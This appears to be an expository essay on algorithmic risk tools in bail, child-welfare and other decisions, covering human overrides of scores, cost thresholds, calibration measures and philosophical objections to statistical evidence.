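*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI model's probability of red and could revise their guess. They earned 12 pence for each point won.

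The AI model was calibrated by design, because for each probability it displayed, half the piles had somewhat more red cards and half had correspondingly fewer. The researchers changed its alignment with the participants by biasing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the displayed probability implied, participants were likely to see too few of them. This made them less confident of red when red was more likely than that probability. A second group saw cards with no bias, and a third saw cards with the opposite bias. A fourth saw cards biased as in the least aligned group, but with probabilities that the researchers had multicalibrated using data from another 302 people. Each group had about 100 members.

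When participants started with the worse colour, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. When they started with the better colour, they kept it one or two percentage points less often. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of alignment, because the groups saw differently biased cards, so their first guesses went wrong in different rounds and for different reasons. The theorem can't explain the gap, because the best rational rule would have done almost equally well in every group.

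The multicalibrated group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards came from the same distribution as the least aligned group's. Its largest violation of alignment was 12 points, compared with 20 in the least aligned group. Decisions improved much less in this comparison, by about two percentage points both for correcting bad guesses and for keeping good ones. The evidence was strong for keeping good guesses but weak for correcting bad ones, where the data favoured an improvement by odds of only 2.6 to 1. The experiment supports only a modest benefit from multicalibration, in a game where people had little expertise to contribute, though the benefit may be larger when multicalibration removes a larger misalignment.

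Reviewers who see many cases might also learn from experience when to trust the score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how alignment affects the speed of learning, using regret, the total value lost over T cases compared with always using the best rule. In general, a learner has to find out separately what to do for each combination of the reviewer's confidence and the score. With H levels of confidence and B levels of the score, regret in the hardest situations grows at least in proportion to √(H·B·T). Under perfect alignment, the learner needs just one cut-off in the score for each level of confidence, and a simple algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(H·T·log T), however finely the score is divided. For example, with four levels of confidence and ten possible scores, the learner needs to find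 four cut-offs instead of 40 separate answers.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran such algorithms on records from the card game and from an earlier study in which people judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census data. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't, except on the census task, where the outcome did not become steadily more common as the AI model's confidence rose. These tests had no human learners. The proof also assumes that the learner finds out the outcome whatever the decision, but a judge who keeps someone in jail never finds out whether that person would have been arrested again if released.

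### Whether judges' overrides add anything

The same missing outcomes make it hard to measure whether judges' overrides are any good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) gets around this problem in a study of 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

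An override can reflect values as well as predictions, since a lenient judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants but want to release more of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 85% who had the lowest scores. The outcome they compared was misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

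Angelova and colleagues estimated what the algorithm's choices would have led to by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released most and others released almost everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, fitted a line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. That value estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the score had been released. They repeated this at many scores to get the algorithm's results across the range of judges' release rates.

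At the same release rate, misconduct among the people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random.

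The 90% figure is fairly secure. It changed little when the researchers counted only new arrests, only missed court dates or only violent offences, and when they weighted offences by their social cost. The comparison with a lottery is much less precise. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could be anywhere from about four in ten to nearly all.

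The judges who made these overrides also had little chance to gain useful private information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report listed the algorithm's inputs and some facts the algorithm didn't use, such as the person's address, details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Few judges would have learned of anything as decisive as a broken leg this way. But the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy is a fairer test here than in settings where reviewers legitimately pursue several aims.

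### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so luck does not explain the differences between judges. To find out why judges differ, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a low-skill group, who each had at least a 90% probability of underperforming the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else. The high-skill group therefore includes more than the 10% of judges who outperform the algorithm.

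The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar scores. Experience, gender, race, political party, having a law degree and having worked as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, although the margin of error is wide.

Both groups were also 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other people with the same detailed score, even though the score already takes that status into account. This looks like double counting, although the algorithm is a simple points system that might give probation too little weight.

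Private information seems to explain the difference between the high-skill and low-skill judges. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the algorithm's inputs, and the two models performed about equally well. Whatever else the judges relied on helped the high-skill group, who did better than their model, and hurt the low-skill group, who did worse than theirs.

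Some of the additions are visible in the reports. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely than high-skill judges to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. After low-skill judges heard a case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts, while the rate for high-skill judges hardly changed.

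In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay when setting bail, and less on race. They also ordered drug and alcohol conditions and pretrial supervision more often, while low-skill judges more often set cash bail. If treatment or supervision prevents some missed court dates and arrests, part of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from reducing risk rather than predicting it. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that cash bail doesn't change misconduct, but that evidence doesn't show whether the other conditions do.

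Most of these judges would do badly if their overrides were tallied, as Meehl wanted to do with experts' exceptions. A rule against overrides would also stop the few who would do well, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which private facts matter and giving them feedback on the people they release. A court could start collecting the evidence needed for this by logging the reasons for overrides.

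### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The strongest field evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing risk scores to the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a child will later be placed outside the home and the chance of another report. It displays the highest score, from 1 to 20, for any child involved. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker must investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise.

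The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores for some families. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers saw. The study used 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from after, all cases in which workers had a real choice.

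Workers did use the tool. The share of reports they investigated rose from 65% to 77% where the recalculated score called for a supervisor's approval, and fell from 61% to 49% where it did not. But they didn't follow wrong scores blindly. Among reports with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, although following the displayed score would have made an investigation less likely.

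The errors still had some influence. The odds of an investigation were about 20% lower when the fault removed a requirement for a supervisor's approval. They were about 19% higher when the displayed score was too high than when it was correct, so workers resisted errors in that direction less.

Fogliato and colleagues stress that the fault was not random. It depended partly on the family's history, so families with incorrect scores may have differed in ways that even the recalculated score missed. Their results give some reason to suspect this. Among the reports that workers investigated, the odds that the county provided services or reopened an earlier case were almost three times as high when the displayed score had been too low. The workers were apparently right to investigate these families, but they may have been responding to an alarming phone call without noticing that the score was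 wrong.

The call screeners were in a much better position to disagree with the tool than the bail judges. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, including the histories that the faulty queries had turned into zeros, so they had the correct values for some of the tool's inputs. The Dutch probation staff who used OXREC had no such way to check its inputs.

The two American studies also measure different things. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' decisions lead to less misconduct than a working algorithm's would, while Fogliato and colleagues asked whether workers depart from a score more often when it is wrong. A reviewer could catch many corrupted scores and still make decisions worse by overriding sound ones. The evidence for overrides is therefore better where reviewers can check the inputs than where they adjust a sound score based on general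 impressions.

Even reviewers who catch errors may catch them mainly in one direction. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues of mistakes people made in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland courts. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but when a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, they gave more lenient sentences.

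## Turning a probability into a choice

The Maryland judges may have thought that an overly harsh sentence is a worse mistake than an overly lenient one. A judge deciding about the person with the 20% score also needs a view on which mistake is worse.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose the judge can either restrict the person before trial or release them without conditions. Restricting someone who would have had no new arrest anyway is a needless intervention, with cost C. Releasing someone who then has a new arrest is a missed one, with cost B. If p is the probability of a new arrest after release, then

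expected cost of restricting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of releasing = p × B

Restricting costs less when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to C, so the judge only needs to decide how bad an arrest is compared with a needless restriction. For the 1,000 past cases with a 20% score, each of three ratios leads to a different answer.

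| Cost of a missed arrest | Threshold | Restrict all 1,000 | Release all 1,000 | Better choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = C | 50% | 800C | 200C | Release |
| B = 4C | 20% | 800C | 800C | Either |
| B = 9C | 10% | 800C | 1,800C | Restrict |

In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) derives the same threshold for a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively, and points out that a court's choice between guilty and not guilty has the same structure. B there is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill. The county's B must also be a net benefit, because a restriction burdens even the people who would otherwise have had a new arrest. If a restriction causes one unit of harm for anybody and a new arrest causes five, preventing an arrest has a net benefit of four. With B = 4 and C = 1, the threshold is 20%. A judge who forgot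 to subtract the harm of the restriction would set B = 5 and get about 17%.

The formula also assumes that intervening prevents the outcome. In Manski's simplest case, surgery always removes a tumour, but few court orders are that effective. If the restriction prevented only half of the arrests, it would save 2.5 units per expected arrest, while each restriction would still impose a loss of one unit, so the threshold would rise to 40%.

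Choosing the wrong side of the threshold does much harm only if the true risk is far from it. The expected loss, compared with the better choice, is (B + C) × |p − t|, where p is the true risk and t is the threshold. If B = 4C, the threshold is 20%, so restricting a person whose true risk is 18% gives a loss of 0.1C, and restricting one whose true risk is 5% gives a loss of 0.75C.

### Who weighs the mistakes

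A county could ask the people who built its tool to set the ratio, or limit them to reporting probabilities. Philosophers of science argued over a similar choice in the 1950s. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

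In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agrees that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concludes that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. The probability that the whole batch is free of active virus might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so the scientist can't judge how bad each possible error would be. On this view, the county's analysts should report 20% and leave B and C to the court.

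Rudner had already answered this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p still accepts a hypothesis, that the probability is p, and has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough. This reply has some force, because an analyst with 1,000 cases can't rule out a true rate of 18% or 22%, and for a judge with a 20% threshold that difference determines the decision. But the decision matters least near the threshold, because the loss per person from a wrong decision is small there.

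Another option, proposed by the philosopher Gregor Betz, is to hedge a claim until it is as certain as "Africa is larger than Australia", so that nobody has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. *Inductive risk* lists Betz among the writers who treat freedom from values as an ideal that scientists should approach "as much as possible". The county's analysts could report that the rate is between 15% and 25%. With 1,000 cases, chance alone would almost never make that false, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The range is enough for judges whose thresholds are 10% or 50%, but a judge whose threshold is 20% needs a narrower one, and then someone has to decide how much risk of error is acceptable.

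In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but that its conclusion still holds for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele drops Rudner's narrow assumption about how scientists report results, and argues that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons. The PSA illustrates this problem because its developers had to fit everybody into six levels. For a person near the boundary between a 3 and a 4, either score overstates or understates the risk, so choosing a score means choosing which error to accept.

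In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas goes further and gives up the ideal. Philosophers had hoped to keep values out of at least the weighing of evidence, but Douglas holds that values can't be completely excluded even there. According to Stamenkovic (2024), the field has clearly moved towards giving values more influence in every phase of research.

For a court, these positions are closer than they sound. Jeffrey is right that the people who build a tool have no special standing to decide how many needless restrictions one arrest is worth, and they may not know the local alternatives to detention. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that modelers and decision-makers often work in different companies, so a default threshold could become a court's policy without anyone at the court choosing it. Rudner and Steele are right that the number itself depends on earlier judgments.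 Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests a workable compromise in which experts state the social values in their advice as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages for different goals. The table of three ratios is a small version of this.

### Judgments already inside the number

Developers must choose which outcome to predict before anyone applies a threshold. Suppose that of the 200 people with a new arrest, courts later convicted 90, and police had arrested 40 for a violent offence. The same 1,000 files then support calibrated scores of 20% for any arrest, 9% for an arrest that leads to conviction and 4% for a violent arrest. A judge with a fixed threshold of 10% would restrict people under the first definition and release them under the other two. But B should change with the definition too, because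 a violent offence does more harm than the average offence that leads to arrest.

The time window matters in a similar way. If the 20% refers to a six-month wait for trial and the risk is constant, the figure for a twelve-month wait is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. A court backlog can therefore nearly double a person's score, though the person is no more dangerous on any given day. A judge who responds by detaining more people is penalizing them for the court's delay.

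Arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as what people do. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will arrest its residents more often for the same conduct. A tool can then be perfectly calibrated for arrests while exaggerating differences in behaviour, and a reliability diagram based on arrests would not show this.

Risk bands add another judgment because they often work as thresholds. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) observe that doctors usually work with low, medium and high categories that lead to different treatment, and rarely need to distinguish 73% from 74%. A threshold t implies a ratio B/C of (1 − t)/t. If a band labelled "high" starts at 20% and triggers a restriction, the county is treating one missed arrest as being as bad as four needless restrictions, whether or not anyone intended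 that. The word "high" can also mislead. In the New Mexico cases that Severson and colleagues counted, about 60% of people with the highest PSA score for new arrest had no new arrest.

### What calibration guarantees

Once a judge has chosen a ratio, calibration makes it safe to compare the score directly with the threshold, provided the judge has no private information. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides this guarantee into two parts. If the judge trusts the scores, the average loss from the decisions will match the loss that the scores implied ("no surprises"), and no other way of using the same scores would have been better ("no regrets").

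The standard measure of such regret is swap regret. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, define it as

swap regret = max over σ of E[U(σ(a), y) − U(a, y)]

Here a is the action that looks best to someone who believes the prediction, y is the outcome, and U is the value of taking that action when that outcome occurs. The rule σ replaces each action with another, for example "release everyone I restricted". A tool is calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts it has swap regret, whatever their options and values.

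If a share v of the people with score v have the outcome, every action's average value in that group is what the judge calculated, so the action that looked best was best. The converse follows from the task of stating a probability under a penalty equal to the Brier score. If the true rate among people with score v is q rather than v, stating q for that group would have given a lower penalty. The total reduction across all scores is the reliability term of the Brier score, which is zero only for a calibrated tool.

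A miscalibrated tool can still be harmless for a particular judge. The mislabelled tool from the Brier score comparison gives half of the people 15% (true rate 5%) and the other half 60% (true rate 35%). A judge who trusts the tool and has B = 4C restricts only the second half, which is the right choice. If B = C, the judge would still restrict the second half, but this would now be the wrong choice. Among 1,000 people, it would cause 325 needless restrictions to prevent 175 arrests, which is 150C worse than releasing them.

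With B = 9C, the judge restricts everyone, for a total loss of 800C. Releasing everyone would bring the loss to 1,800C, so swapping one action for the other doesn't help and swap regret is zero. Yet the judge could have reduced the loss by 250C by releasing only the people with a 15% score. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) uses a stricter measure that catches this mistake, because it lets the judge change the action for each score separately instead of for everyone who received the same action. When both measures cover every possible decision problem, they classify the same tools as perfectly calibrated.

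The guarantee compares a decision only with other uses of the same scores, so even the uninformative tool that gives everybody 20% satisfies it.

### What miscalibration costs

Real tools are never perfectly calibrated, and expected calibration error is a poor guide to how much miscalibration harms decisions. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half, when the true rates are 20% and 80%. The expected calibration error is 20 percentage points. But someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or higher loses nothing, because each prediction is on the same side of that threshold as the true rate.

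Hu and Wu therefore propose Calibration Decision Loss (CDL). For one decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, they calculate how much a trusting person would gain on average if each prediction gave the true rate. CDL is the largest such gain over all decision problems. If ECE stands for expected calibration error, then

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

For the tool with the 15% and 60% labels, the ECE is 0.175, which allows a CDL anywhere between 0.03 and 0.35.

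Gopalan and Hu show that tools can be at either end of this range. Suppose a tool gives everyone 50% when the true rate is 55%. Someone who considers both mistakes equally bad could choose wrongly in every case, for an average loss of 0.10. Now suppose the scores are spread evenly over almost the whole scale and each is five points too high. The ECE is the same, but at any threshold only about 5% of people are on the wrong side, and all of them are close to it. The worst average loss is about 0.0025. Tools with a few broad bands are more like the first case, because one bad label can move everybody in the band across a threshold.

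No finite set of records can reliably measure CDL. If a tool reports scores to many decimal places, everyone in a sample may have a different score. Someone looking back could then replace each score with that person's outcome and seem to have greatly improved the predictions. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that this can make a perfectly calibrated tool look bad in a sample of any size. In their example, where scores are spread between one third and two thirds, the apparent loss is always at least 1/9.

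Rossellini and colleagues call a measure "testable" if finite data can estimate it and "actionable" if a low value guarantees good decisions. A measure can easily have one property without the other. For example, the distance between a tool's predictions and those of the nearest calibrated tool is testable but not actionable. Suppose 75% of people will have the outcome, and a tool gives 74.9% to those who will and 75.1% to those who won't. Its predictions are only 0.1 percentage points from those of a calibrated tool that gives everyone 75%, but a person who acts only when the probability is at least 75% would make the wrong choice in every case.

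Rossellini and colleagues propose their own measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, which covers every interval of scores, such as all those above 20%. For each interval, they add up the differences between outcomes and predictions, divide by the total number of cases, and take the absolute value. The error is the largest result. When choosing between two actions, someone who takes the predictions at face value loses at most twice this error compared with using the best relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order. They defend considering only such relabellings by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

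Gopalan and colleagues show more generally that a finite sample can test order-preserving relabellings but, surprisingly, not the family of all relabellings that change only gradually with the score. Their results also support isotonic regression, a common repair that fits the best order-preserving relabelling to past outcomes. For every decision-maker, a single repair of this kind does nearly as well as the best order-preserving relabelling, so a county could recalibrate its tool without first asking judges for their thresholds.

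Bairaktari and colleagues allow every relabelling and instead change how people use the score. The person randomly rounds the score to the grid point just above or just below it, then acts on the rounded number. If their new measure, Soft-Binned CDL, is at most α, this person's swap regret is at most 4α. In their experiments, Soft-Binned CDL also tracked regret when the best relabelling did not preserve order, while the cutoff measure did not. Bairaktari and colleagues object that order-preserving relabellings miss systematic overconfidence and underconfidence. This seems too strong, since changing 40% and 60% to 20% and 80% preserves the order. Such relabellings miss cases where a higher score goes with a lower risk. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure and proves that it is both testable and actionable.

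A tool with six levels avoids much of this difficulty because hundreds or thousands of people share each label, and a county can count how many of them had the outcome.

### Checking a range of thresholds

A county whose judges disagree about the ratio can still find out whether a tool would help them. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for medical prediction models. For each threshold t, the analyst intervenes on everyone at or above it and calculates

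net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A true positive is an intervention on someone who would have had the outcome, a false positive is an unnecessary one, and n is the number of cases. The factor t/(1 − t) equals C/B, so it converts unnecessary interventions into the same units as missed ones. The analyst then compares the tool with intervening on everyone and with intervening on no one, which has a net benefit of zero.

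The New Mexico cases provide enough data to calculate net benefit for the PSA's new-arrest score, which the table shows per 1,000 people. "Local labels" are the arrest rates observed in New Mexico, and "borrowed labels" are the rates from the sites where researchers developed the tool.

| Threshold | Restrict everyone | PSA, local labels | PSA, borrowed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 110 | 110 |
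| 20% | −6 | 51 | 51 |
| 30% | −150 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | −610 | 0 | −14 |

At a 20% threshold, using the score is worth as much as preventing 51 arrests per 1,000 people without restricting anyone needlessly. At 10%, it adds the equivalent of only about five prevented arrests per 1,000 compared with restricting everyone. At 50%, the local labels lead to the same decisions as releasing everyone, because even the highest score corresponds to a rate of only 40%. The borrowed labels overstate the rate at every score level, but this does no harm at thresholds of 10% or 20%. At 50%, they would lead a judge who trusts them to restrict everyone with a score of 6, which is worse than ignoring the tool.

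These figures assume that restrictions prevent every arrest, and the comparison slightly favours the local labels because it tests them on the cases used to produce them. Even so, a decision curve is more useful to a court than a single accuracy figure. It shows which judges have a reason to use the tool, and judges can read it without agreeing on how much weight to give an arrest.

### When one ratio is too simple

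The same B has to be used for every new arrest, from shoplifting to assault. Suppose 40 of the 200 arrests are for violent offences that are each 16 times as bad as a needless restriction, and the other 160 are each as bad as one. The average is then B = 4C, which gives a threshold of 20%. But for a person who is only likely to shoplift, B = C and the threshold should be 50%. The 20% score doesn't distinguish this person from someone whose likely offence is violent.

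C also varies. A night-time curfew may barely affect one person but make another lose a night-shift job. Manski lets the value of each treatment depend on the patient's characteristics, which gives different patients different thresholds. A court that did the same would assess harm more accurately, but it might also release people with good jobs more readily than unemployed people with the same risk. When places are limited, C depends on other people too. For the last intensive care bed, C is the harm to the next patient of not having it, so the threshold rises as the ward fills up.

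Averages also suit only people who don't care how the harm is spread over good and bad cases. Simeone describes a risk-averse decision-maker, who picks the action with the best result that is guaranteed with, say, 90% probability. Suppose a restriction counts as a loss of one and a new arrest as a loss of five. At 90%, the best result the judge can guarantee by releasing the person with the 20% score is a loss of five, so the judge restricts. At 75%, the judge can disregard the possible arrest and releases. Neither decision would change if an arrest counted as a loss of 50 instead of five. The decision here depends on the level of the guarantee instead of the ratio between the losses, and somebody has to choose that level.

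Manski's doctor weighs harms that mostly fall on the same patient, who can help decide how much surgery is worth enduring to avoid cancer. In the judge's case, a needless restriction harms the defendant, while a missed arrest may harm a stranger. The formula gives the same threshold in both cases. It also treats 800 needless restrictions as equally bad whether 800 people bear one each or 80 people bear ten each, and it cannot represent the view that some restrictions wrong a person no matter how favourable the ratio is.

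## Why a high probability may not be reason enough to act against someone

Under a threshold rule, a high enough probability is sufficient reason to act. Many lawyers and philosophers object that some decisions also require evidence about the particular person, and that without it even a 99% probability is not enough.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) discuss a stadium event attended by 1,000 people, only ten of whom bought tickets. Suppose the organisers sue John, who was there, and have no other evidence against him. The probability that John got in without paying is 99%, and civil courts normally ask only that a claim be more likely than not. By the threshold formula, 99% would even justify a criminal conviction, unless convicting an innocent person is more than 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Yet most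 people feel that John should win. The organisers could use the same evidence to win against every attendee, including the ten who paid.

Now suppose 500 of the 1,000 people paid, and a camera recorded somebody who looks like John climbing the fence. If such a recording is 99 times as likely when John climbed as when he didn't, the odds that he climbed rise from even to 99 to 1. The probability is again 99%, but this time few people would object to a verdict against him. Lawyers call this puzzle the proof paradox, and they call evidence like the recording individualized evidence.

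Courts sometimes treat a high probability as reason enough to act against someone. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan appeals court accepted a claim against Hertz over damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

### Causes and luck

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) suggests that people want evidence causally connected to what the defendant did. In its example, a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six out of ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab. That proportion neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Testimony from a witness who thought the cab looked red would have a causal connection, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party that Red Cab gave for its drivers that evening would also count, since it could explain the accident. So would a drunk driver crashing a red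 cab four blocks further on, because drunkenness could explain both crashes.

Thomson uses a lottery to explain why causes matter. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets. He can rightly be 95% confident that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, and if Bert loses, Alfred was lucky to be right. Suppose that Tice fires 95 pellets at a man, Simonson independently fires five, and a single pellet kills him. A jury that convicts Tice of murder because of the 95% is also lucky if it is right. Thomson thinks that jurors owe defendants more than this because their verdict brings about the penalty, so they need good reason to believe that some fact in evidence guarantees the defendant's guilt. On this view, a witness who is right 70% of the time gives the jury roughly a 70% chance of having such a guarantee, while a 70% market share gives it none.

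Enoch and colleagues object that Thomson relies on a causal theory of knowledge that almost all philosophers have given up. The causal test is also hard to apply to risk scores. A future arrest can't have caused anything in a person's record, but a chaotic life might explain both the court dates someone missed last year and the ones they will miss next month. Missed court dates would then count as individualized evidence. Youth would count too, if impulsiveness explains why police arrest young people more often. The test would then exclude very little of what a typical tool uses.

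### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues call a finding sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, the camera would probably not have shown him on the fence, so a finding based on the footage is sensitive. But the ticket count would have been practically the same, so a court that relied on it would have found against him anyway.

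They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether readers would choose for their children a criminal justice system whose verdicts rest on knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. In their view, choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

Their own reason for distrusting the ticket count is practical and adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and the fine for gatecrashing is $100. If the court relies on the count, John will be fined whatever he does, so he loses $120 if he buys a ticket and only $100 if he climbs the fence. If the court relies instead on a camera that catches nine in ten climbers and nobody else, he loses $90 on average if he climbs and $20 if he buys a ticket.

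The incentive argument has limits, most of which Enoch and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who decides not to rob a shop usually prevents the robbery, so there is no trial at which statistics could count against them. Evidence about motive raises the same incentive problem, but courts readily accept it. Using people's records against them also gives them a reason to keep those records clean. For example, missing a court date raises a person's PSA score for failure to appear in later cases, which gives them a reason to turn up. The PSA also uses age, which people can't change.

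Other philosophers dispute the test itself. Michael Pardo argues that the law should look for safety, roughly the condition that a finding could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Pardo but repeat their doubts about letting theories of knowledge shape legal policy. A later paper that Enoch co-wrote, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, discusses the charge of "knowledge-fetishism" at greater length.

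### Punishing people for their group

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson put the objection in terms of groups in a 2001 article, *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* They discuss Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on earlier trips. Nobody had weighed those drugs, so Judge Jack Weinstein proposed to estimate the amount using statistics about other smugglers. *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004), a blog post about the article, points out that Shonubi's guilt was already settled and that the statistics concerned only his punishment. That makes the article's title less apt, but Shonubi could still have spent extra years in prison because of what other people carried.

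The reference class problem makes this worse, because a different choice of group could have led to a different sentence. On the related question of fairness, Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within some groups doesn't ensure that a score means the same thing for each person, since everyone belongs to many groups.

Enoch and colleagues reply that a court that convicts on statistics punishes the defendant for the crime and not for belonging to a group, just as a court that believes a witness does not punish the defendant for having been seen. A witness's accuracy also depends on the reference class used to measure it. Someone who identifies buses correctly 70% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time by day and 55% of the time on a wet night.

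### The cost of refusing statistics

People trust witnesses and cameras because of how often they have been right before, so perhaps all evidence is statistical. Thomson is willing to accept this. She argues that a causal claim can rest on statistics, and that jurors can be more or less sure that they have the guarantee they need. Her position is consistent, but it gives an innocent defendant little reason to prefer a court that relies on witnesses who are right 70% of the time to one that relies on statistics that are right 99% of the time.

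Refusing to use a better predictor also harms people, including some whom the refusal was meant to protect. Of the 1,000 people with a 20% score, 600 had jobs, and only 10% of those 600 had a new arrest. Suppose the county refuses to use employment because it is a fact about groups. A judge who restricts anyone with a score above 15% would then restrict all 1,000 people. If the tool used employment, the same judge would release the 600 people with jobs, of whom 540 would have no new arrest. The 400 people without jobs would face restrictions either way.

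### Blame, prevention and help

Almost everyone accepts statistics as a basis for some decisions. A doctor can diagnose from base rates, and a customer can avoid a deli because its sandwiches have made people ill before. Enoch and colleagues suggest that relying on statistics for some precautions and some resource allocations doesn't seem even initially suspect. They leave open whether blame is different, because blaming someone may require knowing that the person did it.

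The objection is strongest for convictions, which declare that a person did something wrong. It also applies to the part of a criminal sentence that reflects what the person deserves, since other people's later crimes have no bearing on that. It is weak for a text message reminding someone of a court date. A 20% chance that someone will miss the date is ample reason to send a reminder, and people who didn't need it have little reason to complain.

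Pretrial detention is harder to classify because its official purpose is to prevent harm, but the detainee bears much the same burden as a convicted prisoner. People do sometimes accept confinement on statistical grounds, as in quarantine, but quarantine is usually short and covers everybody with the same exposure. For a long detention, it seems reasonable to require more than a score, such as a threat the person made against a witness. A court that adopts this rule should be willing to acknowledge that it would lose some accuracy.

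An investigation falls somewhere in between. When Allegheny County's score prompts a worker to investigate a report of neglect, the worker looks for evidence about the family. The visit may still frighten them, so the county can't treat it as harmless, but the score doesn't determine what happens to the child.

### The case against predictive optimization

Real risk tools fall far short of the gatecrasher's 99%, since fewer than half of the New Mexico defendants with the highest PSA score were arrested again. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to such tools on grounds that don't depend on the proof paradox. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Examples include COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

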